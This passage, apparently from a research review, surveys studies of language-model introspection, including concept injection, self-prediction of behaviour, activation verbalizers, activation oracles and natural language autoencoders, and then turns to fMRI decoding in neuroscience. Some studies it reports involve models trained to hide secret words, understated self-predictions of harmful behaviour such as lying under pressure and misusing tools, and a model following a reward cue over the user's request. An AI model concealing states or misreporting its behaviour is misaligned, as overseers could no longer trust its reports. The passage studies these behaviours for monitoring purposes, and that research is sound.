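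Macar and colleagues also found that this ability comes from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma reported an injection about as often without one as with one. In another model, the false alarms stopped only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Weakening a trained model's tendency to refuse requests increased detection, which suggests that learned denials were hiding some of the ability. The largest improvement came from training a single vector to add to Gemma's activations on every trial. On 100 concepts not used in this training, detection rose by about 75 percentage points and detection with correct naming by about 55, again without false alarms. Because the added vector was the same on every trial, it could not have carried information about which concept to name. That information came from the concept's own steering vector, which may have supplied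 it only by pushing the model towards the word.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, designed a test that can be scored without a judge or the name of the vector. The prompt contains ten numbered tokens. The researchers inject a concept at one of them, or nowhere, and the model must answer with the token's number or "none". A general tendency to say "yes" doesn't help the model choose among ten numbers. Averaged over several ways of labelling the positions, three small models chose correctly on 44 to 66 per cent of injection trials, compared with 10 per cent for choosing a position at random. They scored below 10 per cent when the researchers injected random directions of the same size, so a large disturbance isn't enough. The results somewhat overstate the models' ability, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had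 worked best in earlier trials. When they shuffled the digits used as labels, one of the models correctly answered "none" on only 13 per cent of trials with no injection.

The correct answer in this experiment is a position that the researchers chose, so they know it for certain. The experiment is therefore the cleanest evidence here that a report can depend on an internal change. But because the answer is only a position, the experiment doesn't test whether the report depends on content. A model could find the right token without identifying what the vector stood for.

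Singh and colleagues (2026), whom Zou and colleagues cite, object that these results may reflect generic anomaly detection, and ask for evidence of a second process that monitors the first. Zou and colleagues answer that detecting an internal change is introspection, provided the report depends on the change internally and does not simply translate it into an answer. They found two groups of attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. One group affects whether the model reports a position, and the other affects which position it reports. This shows some processing between the change and the answer. Whether to call it introspection is partly a matter of definition. A developer could use it as a tampering alarm whatever it is called, but it would not help much with finding out a model's goals.

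### When the injection is over

In most of these experiments, the steering continues while the model answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only during the opening exchange of a conversation, then asked whether anyone had injected a concept. The model could rely only on what it had stored from the earlier text. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one. When they added a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, together with the abstract of Lindsey's study, the probabilities rose to 39.9 and 0.8 per cent.

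The document cannot have worked just by making "yes" seem like the expected answer, since false alarms would have risen too. It is less clear that it taught Qwen how to introspect. With the document, accuracy was 70 per cent when the question gave the true explanation and 84 per cent when it wrongly said that the researchers had retrained the model's weights. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Accuracy also reached 84 per cent with a vague question preceded by meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document reduced accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent. Qwen had some trace of the injection to draw on in each case, and the wording seems to determine whether that trace affects the answer, though nobody has explained very well why.

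Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify the concept itself. They had it choose from a list of nine and measured how many bits of information its choice gave about the correct one. The maximum for nine equally likely options is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. With the straightforward question, the explanatory document raised the figure from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, roughly equivalent to narrowing the nine candidates to four instead of six. The best wording reached 1.66 bits, equivalent to narrowing them to about three. With that wording, the model nearly always identified "programming" but never identified "cats" or "bread".

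This looks like evidence against a mechanism that ignores content. But the choices came from a layer just before the end of the network, whose activations were converted into word probabilities as if it were the last layer. A researcher's reading of a late layer is closer to a probe than to a self-report, and the signal was weaker in the final output. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the stored text can keep traces of a concept even if no mechanism for introspection uses them, and the nine-way test does not rule this out.

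Using the same technique, both teams found outputs that denied an injection even though the model's middle or late layers strongly favoured "yes". In trials where Qwen3-235B and Llama 405B answered "no", injection had often raised the odds of "yes" over "no" in the middle layers to 10 to 1,000 times their level in controls. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that the network contains no trace of the state.

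### States a model can put into words

All the concepts in these experiments have names, because researchers built the vectors from words. Many of a network's states may have none. Macar and colleagues measure how verbalizable a concept vector is by how strongly it points towards its own name:

$$\text{verbalizability}(c)=\max_{t}\; v_c\cdot W_U[t]$$

Here *t* ranges over spellings of the name, such as "Bread" and "bread", and *W* holds the directions the network uses to score possible output tokens. A high value means that adding the vector directly raises the probability of the name. Concepts with high values also tended to lie further along the direction that separates the concepts Gemma detects from those it misses (rank correlation about 0.6). But Macar and colleagues ruled out a vector's alignment with output words as an explanation of detection. Verbalizability in this sense mainly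 concerns which states the network can output as a word.

Zou and colleagues credit Gurnee and colleagues (2026) with the broader task of characterising which representations a model can verbalize. "Bread" is a single token, but a tendency to prefer approval to accuracy when the two conflict would take a sentence to describe, and Lindsey leaves open whether models could report states that represent whole propositions or preferences. A model may sincerely omit a state it cannot verbalize, so its failure to mention a goal is weak evidence that it lacks the goal.

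### Ratings that follow the question

Developers sometimes ask a model to describe its state with a number instead of a word, for example to assess its welfare. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) tested eight models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters, in 100 conversations each. After each answer, the researchers asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, and compared the rating with a probe's reading of the same state. They removed each question before continuing so that it could not affect the rest of the conversation.

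The ratings were only weakly related to the states the probes found during the preceding answer. Even in cases with a significant positive association, the probe explained an average of 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings. When read just before the model gave its number, the probe explained 13.6 per cent in the corresponding cases. Asking for a rating moved the probe's reading by about three standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message. A question about the length of the previous answer moved it just as far, so the shift may be a response to any interruption that asks for a number, rather than a sign that the model became happier or sadder.

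When Martorell and Bianchi steered the models along the probed direction, the average rating moved by 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state, so the direction does influence the rating. But the ratings were not very specific to the state being rated. The rating followed the probe for its own state more closely than the other three probes in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. In Llama 3.1 8B, ratings of happiness followed the probe for interest much more closely than the one for happiness. They also changed little when the question was about the user's state.

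The probes are labels too. Martorell and Bianchi trained them on answers that the models wrote under instructions to act in ways such as happy or sad, bored or interested. The probes may therefore detect the tone of the writing, and a model that rates itself happy while writing in a flat tone is not necessarily wrong. This would weaken the conclusion that the ratings are inaccurate, but it wouldn't explain why a rating of one state follows the probe for another.

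### Descriptions that fit any model

A stated goal is a claim about what a model will do across many situations, so it is less like a report of a single concept such as "bread" than a report of a mood is. Binder and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same behaviour, and took this as a sign of privileged access. Song and colleagues reply that models predict similar models well, and that each model is most similar to itself. Lindsey would call such predictions self-modelling and reserve "introspection" for access to states.

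Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether a model's descriptions of its behaviour are specific to that model. They tested models from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, with nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and misusing tools. Each model estimated how often it would do these things in various conditions, and Blandfort and Pawar calculated how well its estimates correlated with its measured behaviour.

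| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", shown the same questions | 0.28 |
| The average of what other models said about themselves, shown the same questions | 0.35 |

Averaging over several models cancels some of their individual errors, which gives the last row an unfair advantage. A better comparison uses each model's answers separately. These correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models, so a model's answers predicted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own.

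This would mean little if all models behaved alike, since a perfect description of one would then fit the rest. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate how much of the behaviour is specific to each model:

$$\text{specific share}=1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here *r* is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share was only about 0.04 for an evaluation of which school and university subjects are hard for the models, so self-knowledge could add almost nothing. It was about 0.97 for evaluations of whether models follow company policies while using tools. Self-reports did no better in those evaluations, but the models saw only the start of a long task, which would make prediction hard for anyone.

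Models' answers about themselves differed from their answers about AI agents in general in one respect: when they had only a description of the situation and frequent behaviour would be harmful, they estimated their own rate to be about 15 percentage points lower. Blandfort and Pawar advise developers not to be reassured by a model's "I would not", and suggest asking about a generic agent if they can't measure the behaviour directly. Frontier models were not detectably better than small ones at describing themselves, though the data don't rule out a modest advantage.

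They suggest that a tendency across situations exists only in a network's weights, not in the activations for any one prompt. If so, a model's success at reporting injected concepts would not carry over to reporting its goals, because an injected concept is in the activations at the moment of the question. Chalmers's distinction between active and standing attitudes raises the same worry. A model could report every active state perfectly and still have to guess at its standing goals, and the obvious source for that guess is what people have written about AI assistants.

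## Models trained to put activations into words

When a developer asks a model about its goals, the answer may come from what people have written about AI assistants. Researchers can make this less likely by inserting an activation into a language model's input and having the model describe it. As with a self-report, a model produces the description from the state itself, but researchers often treat it as a label in training and grading. How much they can trust it depends on what counted as a correct description in training, which varies by method.

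### Inserting an activation into a prompt

Two methods from 2024, SelfIE and Patchscopes, need no training. A researcher saves an activation from one run of a model and inserts it into a second run, in place of a word that the prompt asks the model to explain. The model then continues the text as it would after any other word. Kharlapenko and colleagues used this kind of technique to get Gemma 2B to explain its own features.

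In the simplest version, the researcher multiplies the activation by a number before inserting it. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* that the best number varies from one activation to the next, and that a small change can produce a fluent description with no basis in the activation. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) note in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that familiar associations between words can also override the activation. For instance, if the activation came from text about a blue banana, the model might describe a yellow one.

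This procedure doesn't define what makes a description correct, so researchers need a separate standard. Pepper and colleagues made vectors for nearly 50,000 Wikipedia topics from requests such as "Tell me about bread", much as Lindsey did for concept injection, so they knew which topic each description should name. When they inserted the vectors into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without any training for the task, its descriptions identified the right topic about 1 per cent of the time.

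### Learning from automated labels

To train a model for this task, researchers need examples of correct answers. Li and colleagues used the labels in Neuronpedia's catalogue. They inserted the direction *v* of a feature at layer *ℓ* and adjusted the verbalizer to make the feature's existing label *E* as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{v,\ell}\big[\log p(E\mid v,\ell)\big]$$

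By this standard, a description is correct if it matches the automated label. Li and colleagues tested the verbalizers on 1,550 features held out of training. Another language model judged how well each description agreed with the catalogue. They also had the verbalizers describe whole activations, which have no catalogue label, and scored those descriptions with a simulator. All scores below are out of 100, and the target model is always Llama-3.1-8B.

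| Verbalizer | Agreement with catalogue labels | Simulator score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (the previous version) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the chat version) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a pre-trained mapping | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without one | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| The label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
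| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The trained verbalizers do more than look up a similar feature, since copying the nearest feature's label scores only 58.5. But models closely related to the target describe its features as well as the target does. This weakens the case that a model has privileged access to its own internals, because the previous version of Llama does equally well without privileged access to the current one.

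Li and colleagues suggest that performance depends on how similar the two models' activations are, and their results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama support this. Its activations differ in size from the target's, so it needs a mapping from the target's activation space to its own. Training that mapping in advance raised its agreement with the catalogue from 63.9 to 74.1. The advantage of a shared space is much larger on whole activations, where even an untrained Llama scored twice as high as a trained Qwen, although the untrained figure is for the best of five insertion strengths.

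Li and colleagues also trained models to predict what happens when someone alters an activation. Qwen3-8B predicted the effects on itself exactly in 64 per cent of cases, against 54 per cent for a Llama model trained on the same task. They compared only these two trained models, so the result doesn't show whether Qwen did better because it has access to itself or because a model benefits from having activations similar to those it explains. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It reports that a small Qwen model decoded the activations of larger models better than verbalizers matched to those models did.

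### Descriptions that beat their training labels

Pepper and colleagues left the model's weights alone and trained only a small adapter, which changes the activation before insertion. One version has just 4,097 adjustable numbers for Llama-3.1-8B:

$$f(h)=\alpha h+b$$

The number *α* sets the strength, and the vector *b* is the same for every activation. Adding *b* accounts for about 85 per cent of the improvement in how well the model predicts the training labels. Like the constant vector that improved Gemma's detection of injected concepts, *b* can't carry information about any particular feature. It probably just gets the model to do the task. Labels also contain a lot of standard phrasing, which a constant vector can make more likely, so the 85 per cent doesn't measure how much of a description's content comes from *b*.

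On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the adapter's descriptions passed a generation test 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the labels used to train it. An adapter can outperform its training labels if their errors are random, because it learns the consistent pattern in the correct labels and the errors have no pattern to learn. Li and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same type, with their verbalizer scoring 45.1 on the simulator test and the catalogue labels 43.3.

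Part of the adapter's lead comes from how the two methods were compared. Each method had six attempts per feature, but the labels' six attempts were copies of the same text. On one set of features from the 8-billion-parameter model, the labels scored 50.8 per cent and the adapter 59.2. Replacing five of the copies with paraphrases raised the labels' score to 56.1, so variety in wording explains more than half of that gap.

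The best adapter only tied with the labels at detection, scoring 0.722 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the adapter with the highest generation score on the same features scored 0.677. Generation tests favor narrow descriptions, so some of the adapters' improvement on them may come from descriptions that are more specific rather than more accurate. The generation test was also lenient, because it counted any text that activated the feature at all as a success.

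A verbalizer that outscores the labels it was trained on is doing more than repeating them. This doesn't show that the model is a better source on its own features than an outside observer, because the test again scores descriptions by which text activates the feature. A verbalizer that described Gemma-2's business feature as "war", based on the feature's effect on the model's output, would fail the test.

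*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) also trains models to explain features from their directions alone, so the verbalizer cannot simply be summarising example passages in its prompt. But a verbalizer's input doesn't determine what makes its training answers correct, and if those answers are catalogue labels, the standard still comes from an outside observer.

### Activation oracles

Activation oracles answer questions about activations instead of writing a single description. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained them from copies of the model under study. The researcher asks something like "Is this a positive sentiment?" and adds the target's activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at a placeholder in the prompt:

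$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The target supplies the direction of the added vector, and the oracle's own activation sets its size. The oracle trained on about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about the instructions the target had received at the start of a conversation. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a passage or predicted the words just before or after the activation. The researchers knew the answers because they had the text the target processed, so an answer counted as correct in training if it was true of that text.

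An oracle could do well on such questions by recovering the text from the activation and answering as any reader would. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave them only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", which doesn't contain the answer to a question like "What is this person's favorite food?" Oracles for the open models answered correctly about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. So oracles can get some information that isn't in the text, though not much of it reliably.

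Activation oracles do better at finding secret words. Researchers fine-tune a model to give hints about a word without ever saying it, and the oracle has to name the word. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles, which were right on between 17 and 65 per cent of samples. The oracles also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, but these ratings did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. One oracle gave 100 for both. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the answer recurred worked much better. An oracle's stated confidence is therefore an unreliable self-report, even though its behaviour provides the information needed for a better estimate.

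Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the particular model one wants to investigate can make it worse at reading that model. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hint at one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and compared oracles trained on different copies. With the models where the effect was clearest, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the hidden word 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model hiding some other word and 35 per cent for those trained on a model hiding the same word.

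The failure is specific to the word hidden by the model the oracle was trained on. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "moon" a high probability and "leaf" a low one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. A probe could still identify the missing word from activations inside the oracle. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 made that word more probable again, so the training seems to have changed the oracle's verbal output more than the information that reaches it.

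A likely explanation is that a trace of the hidden word is present throughout the oracle's training, but no training question has that word as its answer, so the oracle can learn to ignore the trace. A goal that affects a model in every situation might also leave a constant trace, and an oracle trained on that model could learn to ignore it too. The evidence is limited to one small model and five words, and the effect was weaker when the models had learned to refuse questions about their secret instead of giving hints.

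### Natural language autoencoders

The question put to an oracle can suggest an answer, and researchers can only train the oracle on questions they can already answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) test whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation, which requires no questions or answers.

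A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the target model. The verbalizer *V* receives an activation *h* in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor *R* receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training makes the squared distance between the two activations as small as possible on average:

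$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\big[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that a natural language autoencoder uses ordinary English in place of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features, so nobody has to label the features afterwards. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model, cut off at the layer the activation came from. Its state after reading a description differs from the target's state after reading the original text, so a learned mapping converts the first into the second.

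At each training step, the verbalizer writes descriptions of a batch of activations. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions more likely if they led to accurate reconstructions, and the reconstructor's weights change to fit the descriptions better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

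It is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always giving the average activation *h̄*, and 1 if every reconstruction is perfect.

Training two copies of a model only to reconstruct activations doesn't require the descriptions to be understandable, and in early experiments some runs produced garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 the beginnings of many texts and asked it what a language model must be "thinking about" where each one stopped. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This preliminary training gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and training on reconstruction then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

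The descriptions also became more informative on five tests with known answers, although some gains were small. On a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, for example, accuracy rose from 83 to 86 per cent. Anthropic has used the method in safety audits, where it helped investigators find things that didn't appear in a model's ordinary output.

### Editing a rabbit into a mouse

If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should make it possible to change the model's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme.

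They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and used the difference as a steering vector:

$$\Delta=R(z_{\text{edited}})-R(z_{\text{original}}),\qquad h'=h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited description, instead of adding the difference, didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6.

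The experiment tests the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. It shows that the reconstructor turns a change from "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description into a vector with roughly the right effect. A researcher who guessed that the model was planning to write "rabbit" could have written a description by hand, made the same edit and perhaps obtained a similar vector. The verbalizer's description also contained invented lines of verse, but the edit still worked.

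Steering with text about a mouse may also just make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made odd answers more common, although neither word names a number. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it doesn't seem to be reproducible through the public version of the model.

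### Claims that are false of the text

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer produced a description that falsely listed the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" as a source mentioned in the passage. Claims about a passage's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for their themes.

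With more training, the reconstructions improved but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, even though deleting a true claim from a description usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. False claims on the right subject were still useful to the reconstructor. For example, the name of a Korean chronicle indicates that the passage is about Korean history, whether or not the passage mentions that chronicle.

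Some of these claims could accurately describe a target model that had itself misrepresented the text, just as a correctly labeled feature can misfire. It seems unlikely that Opus 4.6 misread its input often enough to explain most of the errors, but comparing a description with the text can't rule out a misreading in a particular case.

Claims about the model's state pose a more serious problem for anyone interested in its goals. Researchers can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but they can't check that way whether the model is planning a rhyme or suspects a test. Claims about the model's state may therefore have a higher or lower error rate than claims about the text.

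### Whether reconstruction can fix meaning

Accurate reconstruction shows that a description contains information about an activation, but the description's English meaning can still be wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence of this from Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. Chalnev took the high retrieval rate mainly as a sign that the method's two parts were working together.

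The formula for the loss explains why. Suppose we have a trained verbalizer and reconstructor, and we swap the words "cat" and "dog" in everything the verbalizer writes. If we also have the reconstructor swap them back before using the description, nothing changes in the result. In general, for any reversible recoding *π* of the descriptions,

$$V'(h)=\pi(V(h)),\quad R'(z)=R(\pi^{-1}(z))\quad\Rightarrow\quad R'(V'(h))=R(V(h))$$

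The new pair has exactly the same loss as the old one, although its descriptions use "dog" for text about cats. So the reconstruction loss can't make "cat" the correct word. The models' starting point favors the ordinary meanings, because both parts begin as models that have learned English, and the actual training also includes a penalty that keeps the verbalizer close to where it started.

An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in the summer of 2026 tested how much the starting point matters by changing the summaries that Claude wrote for the preliminary training and keeping the rest of the procedure the same. In one version, the researchers added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Training on reconstruction removed the sentence completely within 100 steps, presumably because an unchanging sentence uses up space and provides no information about the activation.

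In another version, they told Claude to make every statement in the summaries false. The preliminary training then worked less well, but the final FVE was 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 reached from normal summaries. The descriptions remained almost entirely false, with the share of true claims rising only from 0.08 to 0.7 per cent when another Claude model judged them against the text. With normal summaries, the share fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent, so training on reconstruction made those descriptions less accurate.

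The false summaries still contained some information. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to make everything up, and many of its inventions were on a related subject. That may be most of what the reconstructor needs, since a verbalizer trained only on the part of each summary about the final word reached an FVE of 0.67. The model was also small, and the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate, with about 64 per cent of its claims about themes judged true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that the experiment did not check whether a language model is a valid judge of such claims, but takes the results as a sign that reconstruction doesn't select against false claims. That conclusion seems right, given how similar the two FVE figures are.

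Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, paraphrased descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. If the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a code based on particular English words, translation should have destroyed it. The reconstructor therefore seems to respond to the ordinary meaning of the descriptions. But these tests don't show that the descriptions are true, since a false claim about a Korean chronicle would point to Korean history just as well in French.

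If we treat the descriptions as written in a private language that the two networks share, where naming the chronicle means only that the text is about something of that kind, almost any successful description is correct. A developer who reads it as English will still be misled. Treating "curious" as a model's private word has the same drawback.

Reconstruction can at least favor informative descriptions over empty ones, as the disappearance of Carthage shows. The words get their public meaning from the text used to train the original model, and Claude wrote the early descriptions from passages of text without seeing the activations. Even a method with no labels for individual features therefore starts from an outside reader's guess about what a model would be representing.

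## Brain decoding and subjective report in neuroscience

Neuroscientists also train classifiers to read internal states, and they can compare the results with people's own reports, which we had reason to trust before decoders existed. Since the early 2000s, they have used brain scans to infer what people were looking at, dreaming about or feeling. When a decoder and a person disagree, how much to trust either one depends partly on where the decoder's training labels came from.

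### Training a decoder on brain scans

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into blocks called voxels, about 1 to 3 millimetres wide. A single voxel can contain up to a million cells, according to Haynes in *An Information-Based Approach to Consciousness*.

A scan of 100 voxels is a list of 100 numbers, so researchers can train a linear classifier on such scans as they would train a probe on a model's activations. In Haynes's example, the scans record someone's brain activity while she looks at pictures of dogs and cats, and each scan is labeled with the animal in the picture.

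Older methods averaged the activity across a brain region, which can hide the difference. Suppose two voxels respond to two pictures of dogs with the invented values (4, 5) and (7, 8), and to two pictures of cats with (5, 4) and (8, 7). The averages are 4.5 and 7.5 for both animals, and no cut-off on either voxel separates them. But a decoder can subtract one voxel from the other:

$$s=x_1-x_2$$

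The result is −1 for both dogs and 1 for both cats.

Researchers can train a decoder on labels taken from the stimulus, since they know which picture they showed, or from the person's own report, such as a rating of how much something hurts. A decoder trained on stimuli may identify the picture correctly when the person gets it wrong. If it is trained on reports, it learns to predict what people say, so its success gives little independent reason to doubt them.

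Tong and Pratte (2012), in *Decoding Patterns of Human Brain Activity*, make a related distinction between brain reading and mind reading. Identifying the painting in front of someone is brain reading, since a researcher could get the same answer by looking over her shoulder. The painting could also be decoded from activity in her retina, even if she were in a coma. Tong and Pratte call it mind reading when the decoded state is private, such as which of two paintings she is imagining.

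For private states, the labels often come from instructions. Boynton (2005) describes an experiment in which people looked at two overlapping sets of stripes and attended to one of them. The display stayed the same, but a decoder identified the attended set 80 per cent of the time. The researchers had to trust that people were following the instructions, which is similar to trusting a report.

### Stripes that nobody could report

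Haynes and Rees (2005), in *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli*, labelled brain scans by the stimulus shown. They showed four people gratings (striped patterns) tilted 45 degrees to the left or right and scanned the primary visual cortex (V1), where the cortex begins to process input from the eyes. A decoder using only the most informative voxel was right about 60 per cent of the time. With 20 to 50 voxels, it reached about 80 per cent from a single two-second scan.

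In a second experiment, masking patterns hid the gratings. Each grating appeared for 17 milliseconds between 167-millisecond masks, and the cycle repeated for 15 seconds with the same tilt. Four people then pressed a button to report which way they thought the grating had tilted. They were right 50.3 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, although a fleeting impression at any point in the 15 seconds would have been enough to answer correctly. The decoder, using single scans of 100 voxels in V1, was right about 57 per cent of the time. It was above chance for each of the four people, but it didn't work reliably on the next two visual areas, V2 and V3.

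The decoder did better than the people at identifying the grating, but it didn't show that they were wrong about their own experience. Someone who says she couldn't see the tilt may be right, even though her visual cortex carried some information about it. Haynes and Rees relied on the reports to conclude that selective processing in V1 is not sufficient for visual awareness. That conclusion follows only if the people really were unaware of the tilt.

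Haynes also mentions that people may have perceived a subtle difference between the hidden gratings but been unable to report it or reason about it. He replies that psychologists usually treat an inability to tell two stimuli apart as a strong sign that a person is unaware of the difference. The choice of test matters, however, because "invisible" can refer to more than one condition. *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli* compares faces and houses that people rated as invisible with ones hidden by masks of a fixed strength, and finds that the brain represents the two kinds differently.

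Recordings from electrodes inside the brain also show processing without awareness. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of such recordings, describes an experiment in which written words produced an early response whether or not a mask hid them. Responses about 200 milliseconds after the word appeared were stronger without the mask. A decoder that relied on the early response could identify a word that the person truthfully denied seeing.

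### Dreams and reports on waking

Researchers can't observe dreams directly, so they rely on dreamers' reports. In *Neural Decoding of Visual Imagery During Sleep* (2013), Horikawa, Tamaki and colleagues scanned three people as they fell asleep, woke them when their brain waves showed a characteristic pattern, and asked what they had just been seeing. They repeated this until each person had given at least 200 visual reports. In one report, quoted in Akst's *Decoding Dreams*, a man in a place like a television studio ran from left to right with short steps and then tumbled.

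*Hierarchical Neural Representation of Dreamed Objects Revealed by Brain Decoding* (Horikawa and Kamitani, 2017) describes how the researchers turned these stories into labels. They picked out the words for objects and scenes and grouped them using a database of word meanings. They kept only categories that appeared in at least ten of a person's reports, which left 26 for one person and 16 for another. The comparison excluded any part of a dream that didn't fit one of these categories.

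Horikawa and colleagues trained the decoders on scans of the same people looking at web pictures of each category while awake. They then applied the decoders to scans from the last few seconds of sleep before each awakening. The training labels therefore came from the pictures, and the decoders were tested against the reports. In *Scientists Read Dreams*, a Scientific American article on the project's early results, Kamitani says they could predict with 75 to 80 per cent accuracy whether a man was in the dream. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often men appeared in the dreams.

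Decoding dreams this way relies on the assumption that dreaming of a man produces brain activity similar to seeing one. Some independent evidence supports this. In a study that Haynes describes, a decoder trained on scans of people imagining pictures could also identify pictures they were seeing, though not perfectly. The decoders' success on dreams also supports the assumption, but only if the dream reports are mostly accurate.

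If the decoder detects a man and the dreamer doesn't mention one, the test counts this as a decoder error. But the dreamer may have forgotten him or not thought him worth mentioning. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that their method might eventually reveal activity beyond what people can report. Training the decoder on pictures makes this more plausible than training it only on dream reports would, because its success on pictures doesn't depend on anyone's memory of a dream. However, the experiment can't determine which of the decoder's apparent errors were omissions by the dreamer.

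A decoder that correctly identifies a man in a dream may be detecting shapes or the category itself, and Horikawa and Kamitani point out that this type of classification often doesn't show which. In a later study, they trained decoders to predict how an image-recognition network would respond to 1,200 pictures, then applied them to the dream scans of two of the original participants. The values decoded for the network's middle and later layers matched the dreamed categories, which suggests that the scans contained information about fairly complex visual features.

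### A brain signature of pain

Researchers can compare a decoder's output with the picture a person saw, but they have no equivalent for pain. The temperature of a hot plate is a poor substitute because the same heat can hurt one person more than another. Wager and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, therefore trained a decoder to predict how intense people said their pain was. In four studies with 114 participants, they identified and tested a pattern of activity across several brain regions, which they called a neurologic signature.

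*Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* summarises the results. In 90 to 100 per cent of the individuals tested, the signature distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth, from waiting for pain or remembering it, and from distressing pictures related to social rejection. It matched people's pain ratings more closely than the intensity of the heat, and it responded more strongly when the same heat hurt more. The opiate painkiller remifentanil reduced it substantially. Wager and colleagues thought that such signatures might one day help confirm pain "when self-reports are otherwise suspect" (quoted in Health Imaging).

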